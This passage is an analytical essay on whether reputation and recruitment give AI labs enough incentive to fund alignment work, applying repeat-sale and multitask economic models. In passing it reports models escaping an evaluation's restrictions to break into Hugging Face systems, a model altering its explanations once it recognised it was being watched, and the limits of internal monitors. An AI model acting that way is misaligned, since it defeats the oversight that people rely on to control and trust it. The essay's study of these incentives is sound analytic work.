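# Reputation and recruitment as motives for AI labs to spend on alignment

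## What alignment spending is and who can see it

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its developer intends. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, largely decide for themselves how much to spend on it. Two private motives could keep them spending. A lab wants a good reputation with customers, investors and potential regulators, and it wants to hire good researchers, some of whom will not work for a company they think is reckless. Both motives depend on what outsiders believe about a lab, and outsiders don't see much of what happens inside one.

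Alignment spending is the staff, computing power and delay that a lab devotes to making its models behave as intended. Delay counts because a lab that holds a model back gives up sales and perhaps its lead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list the disadvantages of careful development for a company as the direct expense of testing and research, a lost head start, and products that perform worse or never reach the market.

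Alignment spending has no sharp boundaries. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, separate alignment from the broader aim of "safe AI development", which also covers deliberate misuse by other people. They also see no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful. A lab could defend counting all of its cost as alignment spending, or none of it.

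### How much the labs spend

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it classed computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The public therefore has figures for only one week at one company, which classified the work itself.

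The 6 per cent is also a share of research only. Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and Anthropic's figure leaves out the customers' part. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6 per cent would be about $600 million for the quarter. Some of it went to serving customers, so the true sum on the same accounting is lower.

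The amount a lab spends on alignment could greatly affect the risk of catastrophe, and outsiders mostly have to take that amount on trust. In Gan's baseline, a lab that moves computing power from customers to safety research early in the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. Gan assumes the starting probabilities, so these results are not forecasts.

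OpenAI's alignment spending is harder to work out from its public statements. In August 2026 the company said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure is measured relative to the work being monitored, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6 per cent doesn't show which company does more. In a remark reproduced by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no number.

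Staff figures have the same gap. Late in 2026, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic said that it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow. It didn't give the total number of safety staff before the move, so readers can't work out the share. Anthropic also said it would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called that delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. Outsiders can measure a delay more easily than headcount because they only need to compare two dates. But the lab has to announce the first date, and outsiders can't tell a delay for safety from a project running late.

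In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose a way to get better numbers. Each company would log every computing job with its purpose, user and size, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish each category's share. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, and estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

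### Visible and hidden work

Visible safety work produces something outsiders can examine, such as papers, published policies, benchmark scores, and the reports that labs issue with new models. Hidden work is anything outsiders cannot see or judge, such as monitoring a model inside the company or deciding to postpone a training run.

A lab can describe its hidden work without making it any easier to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that November, describes what the company changed. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and monitors all internal uses in which a model operates tools. It also tests this containment by having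 teams of its strongest models try to break out. Anyone can read the post, but a reader would need access to the containment systems to learn whether they work.

Anthropic's monitoring statistics are also hard for outsiders to interpret. In August 2026 its monitor screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents working inside the company and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards, and the company's staff received about 50 high-priority cases a week. The low block rate could mean that the agents seldom misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior, and only someone who could test the monitor would know which.

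Labs often have good reasons not to publish alignment work. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model can teach attackers how to defeat the defence, and that a method which improves both safety and capability is worth money to competitors. Some researchers also don't want to spend time writing papers. The number of papers a lab publishes is therefore weak evidence of how much effort it puts into alignment or how much risk it poses.

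### Safety as something a buyer cannot inspect

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by using them. A coat that the shopper can try on is a search good, and a restaurant meal is an experience good. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example. A driver who pays for a new part knows that the car runs, but may never know whether the old part would have lasted another five years.

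An AI service has some qualities that users can judge before buying, some they can judge only after use, and some they may be unable to judge even then. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, says that users can usually observe price, interface and speed, while reliability and the later consequences of errors often stay partly hidden even after use. For AI safety, the useful distinction is between ordinary faults and rare ones.

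When a model invents a legal citation, insults someone or leaks a file, the customer notices, complains and perhaps changes supplier. Not every wrong answer comes to light, but enough do for the lab to feel the consequences. Delaney and colleagues find that reputation gives labs more reason to train models on human feedback than to develop techniques for supervising future, more capable systems. Training on human feedback makes offensive answers less likely and so spares a lab embarrassment now, while the supervision techniques are too immature to help the products on sale.

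Protection against rare, delayed or catastrophic misbehaviour is a credence good, partly because a firm's own use of a model reveals little about very rare failures. If a firm has sent a model 10,000 independent requests without a serious failure, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but it can conclude very little about a failure that occurs once in ten million requests. The firm's requests may also look nothing like the situation in which the failure would occur. A model may also behave differently when it is observed. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* recounts that when OpenAI tested whether its GPT-6 Astra model could evade oversight, the model began to recognise that it was being watched and altered its explanations.

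The problem is worse for AI than for car repair, where the mechanic generally knows whether the part needed replacing. Askell and colleagues warn that the safety of an AI system may be extremely hard to measure even for people who understand its technical details, so even an honest lab can overrate its product's safety and spend too little on improving it.

### What each audience can observe

Before they buy, customers can compare price, speed and benchmark scores, and can read whatever the lab has published about safety. Once they use the product, they quickly learn how well it does their work, but they learn of its rarer dangers late or never. Anthropic counts on customers seeing the benefits. Its registration statement for selling shares to the public describes individuals who experience the value of its Claude models "firsthand" and then press their employers to adopt them. In the same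 document, Anthropic warns that some capabilities may come to light only after a model is in use. Both passages appear in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that markets do much to encourage safety when buyers and companies both have accurate information about it. Buyers avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it, and its maker loses reputation. But buyers who cannot assess how risky an AI system is cannot adjust what they will pay. Suppose a failure would cost a firm $1 million, and the yearly chance of one is 1 per cent with one lab's model and 3 per cent with a rival's. An informed buyer would pay up to $20,000 a year more for the safer model. A buyer who cannot tell the two apart will pay the same for both, and the careful lab has to absorb the cost of making its model safer.

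Askell and colleagues argue that if buyers wait and watch for failures after release, as they do with many products, everyone is exposed to harm in the meantime, and that this approach fails when the harm is irreversible. They add two problems that better information would not solve. Many harms fall on people who never bought the product, so even perfectly informed customers would pay only to reduce the part of the risk they bear themselves. And when the first company to market gains most, each lab has reason to cut safety work to move faster, which pushes its rivals to do the same. The second problem depends on a first-mover advantage, which they grant may not exist. They also assume throughout that companies seek only profit, which they consider a worst case and do not believe.

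Investors get a different set of documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that its models could develop faster than its safeguards, and that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School calls this a governance issue with consequences for society, beyond ordinary technology risk.

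A list of dangers is still a poor guide to what a company spends on preventing them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, to sound like a normal company. If he is right, investors get a different account of the company from the one its researchers hear. After buying, shareholders see financial results and news of incidents. They can sell if they dislike what they learn, but they may not be able to change how the company is run, since by Mowshowitz's reading the founders will keep control through a special share.

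Regulators mostly read what labs write about themselves. Several American states now require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Anthropic supported those laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in June 2026 that transparency alone is no longer enough. Once a model is in use, regulators also learn of incidents, though often in the lab's own words. In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six. Askell and colleagues expect a regulator who cannot measure risk to be too strict or too lax. Amodei has since proposed mandatory outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's. Such evaluators would see work that published policies cannot show, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the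 company plans to admit them.

Job candidates see the same papers and policies as everyone else, but they can also learn something about a lab by talking to its staff. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, says that talking to Anthropic's technical staff can be a very different experience from talking to people at other labs, though he finds their grasp of the problem insufficient too. Delaney and colleagues think a lab with a better reputation for safety will probably attract the best talent more easily, but they present this as a reasonable expectation, not a measured effect.

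Once hired, a researcher can see things that the other three audiences cannot, such as whether the monitoring team has enough people or whether a warning ever delays a launch. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major model, which outsiders relied on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he resigned in October 2026 after more than three years, saying that the company fixes problems only once they emerge and that its safety culture is broken. This is one person's judgement, and colleagues who stayed may disagree, but he thought much worse of the company than a candidate reading those reports might have. Even insiders can observe effort more easily than results, and they can't verify whether the effort is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

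### Three positions on the private motives

Observers disagree about what reputation and recruitment can achieve. Anthropic has long argued that one lab's safety practices press its rivals to adopt them too, which it calls a race to the top. As Dubach summarizes the argument in *Two Anthropics*, safety-minded labs must stay at the leading edge of capability, and their competition on safety then leads the others to improve, because a lab that falls behind on safety risks losing customers and researchers.

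Critics who speak of safetywashing, which means presenting an organisation or its work as safer than it is, expect labs motivated by reputation and recruitment to spend on what people notice. They say these labs will fund papers, pledges and solemn talk about future danger, and spend less on work that nobody sees. In Tom's Hardware, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he believes many of the labs' safety views are sincere, but thinks commercial interest is a major factor in a market where cheaper rivals are catching up.

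Others hold that reputation and recruitment motivate alignment work only where outsiders can check it. They argue that a lab will do the work to protect its reputation if someone independent can catch it falling short, and otherwise has reason to do only the parts outsiders can see. Anthropic comes close to this view when it asks for outside evaluators with inside access.

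## When reputation can pay for safety that buyers cannot check

A firm has reason to maintain quality that buyers cannot check if its good name earns extra profit that it could lose by cutting corners. Economists worked out this argument in the early 1980s for ordinary products. Applied to an AI lab, it gives a rough limit on how much safety work reputation alone could sustain, and the limit falls quickly as neglect becomes harder to detect.

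### The repeat-sale argument

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what keeps a firm honest about quality when no court will enforce its promises. In their model, buyers cannot tell a good product from a minimal-quality one until they have bought and used it. The other assumptions strongly favour honesty. Buyers share what they learn at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future customers for anything they would have to take on trust, and it cannot start again under a new name.

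Even then, a firm that sells at the ordinary competitive price will cheat. It makes no extra profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave, and it gains immediately by passing off cheap goods as good ones. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the minimum quality they can check, so better products disappear from the market even if buyers want them. An honest firm therefore needs a price above cost. This gives it a reputational rent, the extra profit it makes because others believe its quality is high. It stays honest as long as the future rent it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

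Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result and added that the premium repays a firm for the cost of building its reputation. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), the working paper behind that article, had already calculated how large the premium must be. A firm with a good reputation can always cut quality to the minimum, sell once more at the old price and leave the market. To make that unattractive, the price has to exceed cost by at least the interest rate multiplied by what the firm would save by cutting quality. If a careful version of a product costs $100 to make, the bare minimum costs $60 and interest is 10 per cent a period, the careful version has to sell for at least $104.

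That figure holds only if buyers discover the true quality one period later. Some attributes, such as Shapiro's example of safety features, are hard to detect even after purchase. If buyers discover the truth only some of the time, the interest rate in the calculation must be divided by the probability that they do so in each period. The careful product must then sell for $108 if that probability is 50 per cent, and for $500 if it is 1 per cent. At $500, buyers would pay five times the cost of production for a quality they could rarely confirm.

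Guarantees do not remove the problem. Shapiro mentions a washing machine with a one-year guarantee that the buyer expects to last ten years, which leaves the seller plenty of room to cut quality. A legal minimum standard helps more in his model, because a firm saves less by cutting quality when the minimum is higher. If the law in the example raised the minimum from $60 worth of quality to $80, the premiums would halve, but buyers who wanted the cheapest version could no longer get it.

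Reputation can work even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after using a product. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, found that better firms still end up with more customers in that case, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But a lab whose neglect hasn't yet caused a failure won't lose customers this way. The reward for good quality also comes with a delay, and Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that this leads sellers who choose their quality once and for all to choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed.

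### How much safety effort a lab's reputation can sustain

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for an AI lab, which I illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a lab's reputation for safety earns it a rent of π each period, and real safety effort costs c each period. A lab that neglects safety saves c and keeps the rent until outsiders find out, which happens with probability q each period and ends the rent for good. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar of next period's profit, so a lab with δ = 0.9 values that dollar at 90 cents.

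A lab that keeps up the effort earns π − c in every period, and that stream of profit is worth (π − c)/(1 − δ) today. A lab that neglects safety earns the full π for as long as it escapes detection, which is worth π/(1 − δ + δq). Effort is the better choice when (π − c)/(1 − δ) is at least as large as π/(1 − δ + δq), and rearranging gives:

c ≤ πδq / (1 − δ + δq)

This is Shapiro's premium in another form. The rent left after paying for safety, π − c, must be at least c times the interest rate, divided by q.

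Suppose π is 100 and δ is 0.9. If outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of detecting neglect in each period, reputation can sustain safety spending of up to about 82. If the chance is 1 per cent, it can sustain about 8. If outsiders can never detect neglect, it cannot sustain any, however valuable the lab's good name is.

A small improvement in detection matters most where detection is poor. Raising q from 1 to 10 per cent lifts the ceiling from about 8 to about 47, while raising q from 50 to 100 per cent lifts the ceiling only from 82 to 90. Outside evaluators working inside a lab could therefore change its incentives a great deal even if they missed most lapses, as long as their findings reached the people whose opinion the lab depends on.

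The value of q also differs between kinds of safety work at a single lab. Insulting answers and leaked files come to light within days, so q is high and reputation can pay for most of the work that prevents them. Subscriptions and daily use also help, because in Shapiro's model frequent purchases strengthen reputation by letting customers punish a lapse sooner. But frequent use does little to expose a weakness that appears once in ten million requests, or only in a future, more capable model. For work on those problems, q may be close to zero unless an employee speaks out or an auditor checks for them.

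### Changing the assumptions

Changing the assumptions one at a time moves the ceiling a good deal. Unless stated otherwise, π is 100 and δ is 0.9.

| Assumption | Ceiling if q = 0.5 | Ceiling if q = 0.01 | Ceiling if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 82 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Detection costs the lab only a fifth of its rent | 16 | 1.7 | 0 |
| The lab discounts the future heavily (δ = 0.5) | 33 | 1.0 | 0 |
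| Rent and safety costs both grow by 5 per cent a period | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| A rival's accident ends every lab's rent with a 10 per cent chance each period | 68 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Leaders value the safety work itself at 10 a period | 92 | 18 | 10 |

Customers may stay with a lab after a scandal, especially if they have built their own software around its model. Only the rent that a lab stands to lose gives it a reason to take care. If detection costs it a fifth of the rent, and it spends nothing on safety afterwards, the ceiling on the safety spending that reputation can support is a fifth of what it would be if the lab lost all the rent.

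A lab in a race has less reason to protect future profits if it expects the contest to end within a few years or fears falling too far behind to recover, because it may never collect them. If everyone knew which period would be the last, no lab would have reason to protect its reputation in that period. Buyers would foresee this and pay no premium then, which would remove the reason for care in the period before, and so on back to the start. A fast-growing market gives a lab more reason to protect its reputation, because a good name will be worth more later than it is now.

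The rent depends on how much competition a lab faces. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews the economic theory of product safety and reports that reputation can stand in for information buyers lack, but less well as more firms enter or their products become more alike. He also cites studies in which firms with thin operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. These findings fit the repeat-sale argument, but a shortage of money could explain them just as well.

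A lab may spend too little on preventing a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes. At δ = 0.9, a rent of 100 in every period is worth 1,000 in total. Suppose neglect adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each period of a disaster that does 1,000,000 of harm to other people. It would be worth spending up to 1,000 a period to avoid that risk, but a lab with no other assets, and no other chance of getting caught, would spend at most about 0.9.

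Owners want to keep their company alive, which can make them more careful. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm's owners stand to lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If damages from an accident are the main threat to the firm, it may take more care than is efficient. If ordinary business failure is the main threat, it spends even less on care than a judgment-proof firm would, because each dollar spent on safety brings failure closer. Trout thinks ordinary business failure is the main threat for frontier AI labs, since they worry more about competitors than about rare accidents.

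Of the cases here, only leaders who value safety for its own sake keep a lab spending when nobody can detect neglect. Klein and Leffler rule out such leaders by assuming that managers place no value on honesty. If leaders would give up 10 a period for the satisfaction of doing the work properly, the ceiling is 10 higher at every value of q. These leaders still need the money, and enough control over the company to spend it this way when investors would rather they didn't. They can also be sincere and wrong. Trout points to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many well-meaning people can each act alone on imperfect knowledge. The more labs that could release a dangerous system, the greater the chance that one wrongly judges it safe.

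### When one lab's accident hurts them all

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers know which firm made the product. They note that when buyers can't tell, poor quality from one firm reduces sales for every firm in the industry, so each has less reason to maintain its own quality. AI users usually know whose model they are using, so a lab bears most of the blame for its models' ordinary faults. After a catastrophe, though, the public and legislators may turn against the whole industry.

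Trout expects this in AI, drawing on the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011, each country's nuclear industry faced a severe backlash from the public and regulators, even against plants that had nothing to do with the accident. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. The accidents also strengthened anti-nuclear movements in other countries, such as Germany and Switzerland.

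A shared reputation weakens each firm's reason to take care. Suppose five labs each earn a rent of 100 a period, and a disaster at one would end the rent of all five. The total loss would be 500 a period, but each lab counts only its own 100 when deciding how careful to be. It also benefits from the other four labs' caution whether or not it is cautious itself. And if it thinks a careless rival may ruin the industry anyway, it expects to lose less future rent by being careless. With a 10 per cent chance of that ruin in each period, the most safety spending that reputation can sustain at q = 0.01 falls by about half, from 8.3 to 4.1.

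Labs also have less reason to fund safety research because they pay for it up front, while the techniques they discover often spread to competitors that did not pay. Trout concludes that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research, as opposed to small improvements in methods they already use, such as training models on human feedback.

The American nuclear industry eventually overcame much of its free-rider problem. After Three Mile Island, plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other", a phrase Trout borrows from the political scientist Joseph Rees, and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants, grades them and presses poor performers to improve. The industry's mutual insurer covers only owners who belong to the institute, and it uses the institute's results in setting premiums. Trout regards the institute as an unusually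 effective case of an industry regulating itself.

Because nuclear plant owners shared a reputation, they had a reason to improve safety at each other's plants, but also a reason to keep the public from learning about failures there. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, evidence of bad practice at both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended out of court. An AI lab that learns of a rival's alignment lapse might likewise prefer to deal with it quietly.

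Self-regulation also relied on the government. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence. Some scholars argue that the industry kept policing itself only because it feared stricter regulation. AI labs have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Trout sees as a possible start but far from equivalent to the institute.

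Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual company owned by the labs it covers. Premiums would turn a rare future loss into a regular cost that a lab could reduce by being careful, and the insurer could fund safety research that no single lab would pay for. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, although he says it did not fund the research. Liability insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owners were already covered, and Trout treats this as a reason to prefer mutual insurers over ordinary ones.

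### Who pays the lab for a safer model

Many people use AI models through another company's product, so the lab's direct customer is a business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab that sells access to its model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The example is travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the lab suffers no direct harm. The lab still has a motive to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and the lab can therefore charge them more.

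The lab in the model first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the lab over the access fee, decides how much further safety training to do itself, and competes for customers. Tsoy assumes that accidents become rarer as safety training data grows, with diminishing returns, as machine-learning researchers have found for other kinds of error. The lab's data helps every firm, but each example helps a firm less than one it collects for its own product.

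Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each tries to win customers from the others by lowering its own costs. The lab may spend too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work but bargaining leaves it only part of the value. A lab that kept half of the savings would stop investing once an extra dollar spent on safety saved the firms only two dollars, although further spending would still save more than it cost. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so when each bargains over its fee separately.

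Flat subscription fees lead the lab to invest more than charges per unit of text do, because per-unit charges discourage the firms from using the model. Having more customers also raises the lab's investment, since the same training benefits all of them. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum level of safety never reduces total investment, but a very strict one could lead firms not to use the model or drive the lab out of the market. He finds much the same behaviour when the lab is itself liable for accidents.

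Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. A smooth relation between training data and accidents makes sense for errors that happen often enough to be counted. The firms also know how much the lab has invested when they bargain, and can pay for it. If they could not see the lab's safety work, the fee could not rise to reflect it, and the lab would have even less reason to do the work than in Tsoy's results.

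### When most buyers cannot read the evidence

In the preprint *AI as a Credence Good*, Xufeng Zhang, Han Li and Shenghui Bao start from the opposite assumption, that buyers often can't judge reliability even after using a model. Two companies each choose whether to offer a basic model or a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. A company with the reliable model can pay for certification, such as an outside audit or a standard report. The certificate is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The rest see only the model's cost and slower speed.

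Suppose the extra reliability is worth $10 a month to every user, and the slower speed makes the model worth $4 less to each of them. If 30 per cent of users understand the certificate, the average user values the reliability at $3 when choosing. The better model then looks $1 worse than the basic one, although it is $6 better before any difference in price. The company can spend more on certification to increase the number of users who understand it.

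The three authors describe a "quality trap", a range of development costs in which both companies offer the basic model, although users and companies together would be better off if one offered the reliable version. More certification helps only by influencing users who can understand it. Legal liability for errors does not depend on those users, because it makes the basic model more expensive to supply. In their analysis, liability always makes reliable products easier to sustain.

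In the model, no one can lie about quality, so a market could undersupply reliability even without safetywashing. In practice, a lab can also publish reports that look like certification but are less informative. The authors leave out reputation and analyse a single round of competition. They argue that this suits a market where users may never learn whether they were well served, because reputation forms slowly there and on poor information. The preprint relies on theory rather than data on AI companies. It also counts only benefits to users, so it is of little use for judging harm to anyone else.

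### Whether the press can do the checking

Journalists might find out what buyers cannot. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) simulate companies that choose between safe and unsafe products, and users who can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of media outlet. A good outlet investigates, usually identifies safe and unsafe companies correctly, and costs its readers something. A bad outlet is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, companies and users tend to copy the strategies that have worked best for others like them.

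In this model, media coverage can keep products safe without government. In the main runs, the good outlet is right 90 per cent of the time and a company gains 0.4 each time a user adopts its product. If every user followed that outlet, a safe company would win 90 per cent of users and an unsafe one 10 per cent, so safety would be profitable as long as it cost less than 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation breaks down at a lower safety cost of about 0.25, probably because not all users keep following the good outlet. It also breaks down if reading the good outlet costs more than about 0.35, or if its reporting is too inaccurate.

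When most companies are safe, paying for good journalism seems a waste, and users begin to adopt every company's AI. Unsafe companies then exploit them until good journalism is worth paying for again, and the cycle repeats. The outcome also depends on where the market starts. Of more than a million starting mixtures of companies and users, 38.6 per cent ended with every company unsafe and nobody adopting AI. In simulations with small populations and occasional random changes of strategy, the market could escape from that state.

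Reports that mistakenly condemn careful labs weaken the incentive to take care. If outsiders wrongly condemn a careful lab with probability e in each period, the ceiling in the repeat-sale condition becomes πδ(q − e)/(1 − δ + δq). Reputation therefore rewards care only to the extent that outsiders are more likely to condemn a careless lab than a careful one. With q = 0.5, raising e from 0 to 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 82 to about 65. If q and e are equal, the ceiling is zero.

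The press can identify ordinary faults. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues begin with Google's AI search feature, which in 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The answer spread through social media and then the news, and Google changed the feature. Anyone could see what was wrong with that answer, but reporters who want to know whether a lab has enough people monitoring its unreleased models have to rely on documents, insiders or the lab's own account. In this model, if reports on such work were right only half the time, buyers who followed them would give a company no reason to do the work. The model also leaves out harm to people who never used the product, so its press punishes companies only for hurting their own customers.

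## Why rewards for visible work can draw money from hidden work

Reputation rewards a lab for safety work that outsiders can see, or that they might catch it neglecting. Published research and internal monitoring draw on the same researchers, computing power and management time, so when one of them starts to bring a greater reward, the lab has a reason to move people out of the other.

### Rewarding one task out of two

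*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied this problem in ordinary jobs, beginning with the debate over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the test did not measure. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

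In a model with a single task, the main argument against performance pay is that it makes the worker bear risk. When a worker divides effort between two tasks, pay also affects how much effort goes to each. Holmstrom and Milgrom show how strong this effect can be with the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing without them. The builder is willing to work some hours without extra pay, so on a fixed fee he divides those hours as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder earns more by moving time from detail to finishing on time, so he stops spending any on detail. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure.

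That result depends on the assumption that a teacher can shift time freely from one task to the other. If teaching basic skills also made it easier to teach thinking, a reward for test scores would improve both. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their theory is indirect. Electronics firms, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents where it was hard to measure what each salesperson sold.

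They suggest that an employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured one, or split the job, so that one person does the measurable work under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage. A lab's leaders can split the job by giving internal monitoring its own staff and budget and not judging that team by its publications. Weakening the reward is harder. An employer can cut a harmful bonus, but nobody sets the reward for a good reputation, and customers, investors and job candidates cannot coordinate to admire papers less.

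### A lab that divides its safety work

A small model with invented numbers shows how the same problem could arise in a lab. The lab chooses an amount v of visible work and an amount h of hidden work. Each unit of visible work brings it a reputational reward of B. Each unit of hidden work is worth m to the lab itself, perhaps because it prevents costly accidents inside the company or because the leaders care about the result. The lab's gain, after the cost of the work, is:

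Bv + mh − (v² + h²)/2 − kvh

Each extra unit of either kind costs more than the one before. The number k, which is below 1, measures how much the two kinds compete. If k is 0.5, each unit of visible work adds half a unit to the cost of the next unit of hidden work. The lab expands both kinds until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which means that B = v + kh and m = h + kv. Solving the two equations gives:

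v = (B − km)/(1 − k²) and h = (m − kB)/(1 − k²)

The reward for visible work, B, has a minus sign in the formula for hidden work, h, so raising B reduces h as long as k is positive. The table uses k = 0.5 and m = 4, and counts each unit of hidden work as one unit of real safety.

| Reward for visible work (B) | Visible work | Hidden work | Total work | Safety if a visible unit adds 0.3 | Safety if a visible unit adds 0.7 |
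|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

If each unit of visible work adds only 0.3 units of safety, the lab doubles its safety work from 4 units to 8 while its safety falls from 4 to 2.4. The lab has deceived nobody, because all the work is real and helps a little.

If each unit of visible work adds s units of safety, raising B by one changes total safety by (s − k)/(1 − k²), as long as the lab does some of both kinds of work. Reputation therefore makes the lab safer only if s is greater than k, meaning that a visible unit adds more safety than the hidden work it displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward has the same threshold. An employer who could measure visible work perfectly, and valued it at 0.3 against 1 for hidden work, would set a reward of −0.2 for visible work, which is a small penalty.

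Once B passes 8, a bigger reward improves safety again, because hidden work has already fallen to zero and each further unit of visible work adds 0.3. But B would have to rise to about 13.3 to bring safety back to 4, and the lab would then be doing more than three times as much work for the same result.

No one has measured s or k at an AI lab. I expect k to be high where the same few specialists must either write papers or study the company's own unreleased models, and lower where the tasks need different resources, such as lawyers for a policy and chips for monitoring. It could even be negative if a published method helps the internal monitoring team, or if good papers attract researchers who then work on monitoring. With k at −0.25, raising B from 2 to 8 increases hidden work from 4.8 to 6.4.

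Rewarding hidden work directly is more reliable. Suppose the lab in the last row of the table lets in an auditor who can judge its hidden work, which raises m from 4 to 7. Hidden work rises from 0 to 4, visible work falls only from 8 to 6, and safety rises from 2.4 to 5.8. The repeat-sale argument implies that m can include such a reward only if outsiders might notice neglect.

### When outsiders can believe a signal

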